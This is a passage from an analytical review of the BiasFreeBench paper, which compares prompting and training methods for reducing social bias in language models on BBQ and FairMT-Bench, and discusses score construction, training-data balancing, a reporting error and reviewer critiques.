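| Llama 3.1 8B | BFS on BBQ | "Unknown" answers on BBQ | Stereotypical share of other BBQ answers (equal split: 50%) | BFS on FairMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 24.6% | 63% | 76.8% |
| Self-Awareness | 52.6% | 22.1% | 61% | 89.2% |
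| Self-Reflection | 82.7% | 66.2% | 51% | 83.0% |
| Self-Help | 95.5% | 93.2% | 65% | 78.8% |
| CoT | 82.8% | 70.3% | 58% | 94.4% |
| SFT | 52.1% | 12.8% | 55% | 82.1% |
| DPO | 58.6% | 37.3% | 66% | 82.5% |
| Task Vector | 82.8% | 72.4% | 62% | 80.6% |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1% | 16.3% | 64% | 88.7% |

On average, prompting did better than training on both tests and for all six models that received both kinds of method. CoT had the best score in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and test. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, prompting generally worked better on larger models, while training worked about equally well at every size. Task Vector was often the best training method on BBQ, but it badly damaged the models. Llama's accuracy on a test of cause and effect fell by 34 points.

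The score, though, combines how often the model declines to choose a person with how balanced its choices are when it does choose. Self-Help made Llama decline nearly every BBQ question, but when the model did choose a person, it chose the stereotypical one about as often as before. SFT made the choices more balanced, but the model also declined less often, so its score didn't improve. These questions don't contain enough information to answer, so "unknown" is correct and declining more often is an improvement. But Xu and colleagues left out the BBQ questions that do contain enough information, so their results can't show whether Self-Help also makes a model decline questions it should answer.

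A reviewer of the conference version by Xu, He and colleagues (2026) also pointed out that the BBQ prompts offered only two people as answers, while models earned credit for a third answer. When the team added "Unknown" as an option, Llama's original score rose from 52.4% to 71.0% and Qwen2.5's from 44.3% to 94.9%. Much of Qwen's apparent bias therefore came from the question format.

#### Training data and other kinds of bias

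SFT, DPO and Task Vector all used StereoSet's follow-up sentences, 8,497 examples in total. Safe RLHF used a separate safety dataset. Race accounts for 3,923 of the StereoSet examples and religion for only 319, so Xu and colleagues resampled them to give each of the four categories about 2,100. Each religion example therefore appears about 6.6 times on average.

They tested SFT and DPO on four models with both versions of the data. The balanced version did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance, since a fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 16 tosses about 23% of the time. SFT and DPO ranked in the same order with both versions in seven of eight cases. This is encouraging, but both versions use the same sentences, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a different corpus.

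One error in the paper affects the SFT results in particular. Mistral's BBQ score after balanced SFT is 81.17 in the main results but 41.17 in the comparison of balanced and unbalanced data. The original model scored 81.24, so SFT either left the score almost unchanged or roughly halved it, depending on which figure is correct.

Xu and colleagues also trained models on one kind of bias and tested them on all nine kinds in BBQ, including age and disability, which are not StereoSet categories. DPO with only gender examples did about as well as DPO with all four kinds, while SFT generalised best with all four. They suggest that the gender examples are of higher quality and may indirectly cover other biases. The single-category training sets kept their original, unequal sizes, so the runs differed in the number of examples as well as the type of bias. But the gender set has only 993 examples,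 so its size can't explain why it did so well.

#### Which data problems remain

BiasFreeBench avoids several problems of the older studies. None of its methods needs an attribute list, and its training and test items come from different datasets. Its tests have enough questions to keep sampling error small, about 0.4 points on BBQ if the questions are independent, although many share a template.

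The reviewer who questioned the "unknown" answers also said the paper was unclear about repeated runs, and another reviewer asked for confidence intervals. Xu and colleagues replied that tests with more than 10,000 items give stable results without repetition. That answers the concern about test items, but a single training run can't show how much results from SFT or DPO vary between seeds.

Another reviewer objected that a method's measured bias depends heavily on its training data, so a uniform benchmark of methods may not make sense. Xu and colleagues answered that this dependence is why researchers need a shared setup. They are right about comparing methods on StereoSet, but the reviewer's point still applies to any claim that prompting is better than training in general, because a training method might do much better with other examples. One of StereoSet's anti-stereotypical replies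 describes a physicist as "a young woman with perfect vision", which reverses a stereotype but does little to train a model to respond that it lacks information.

The names of the bias categories now serve some of the same purpose as an attribute list. On BBQ, the Self-Awareness and CoT prompts name the kind of bias that the question tests, such as age. An ordinary user's question wouldn't include that label. On FairMT-Bench, the prompts mention only "social" bias, and both methods still do well, so they don't depend entirely on the label. A study could easily check how much the label helps on BBQ by using the general wording there too.
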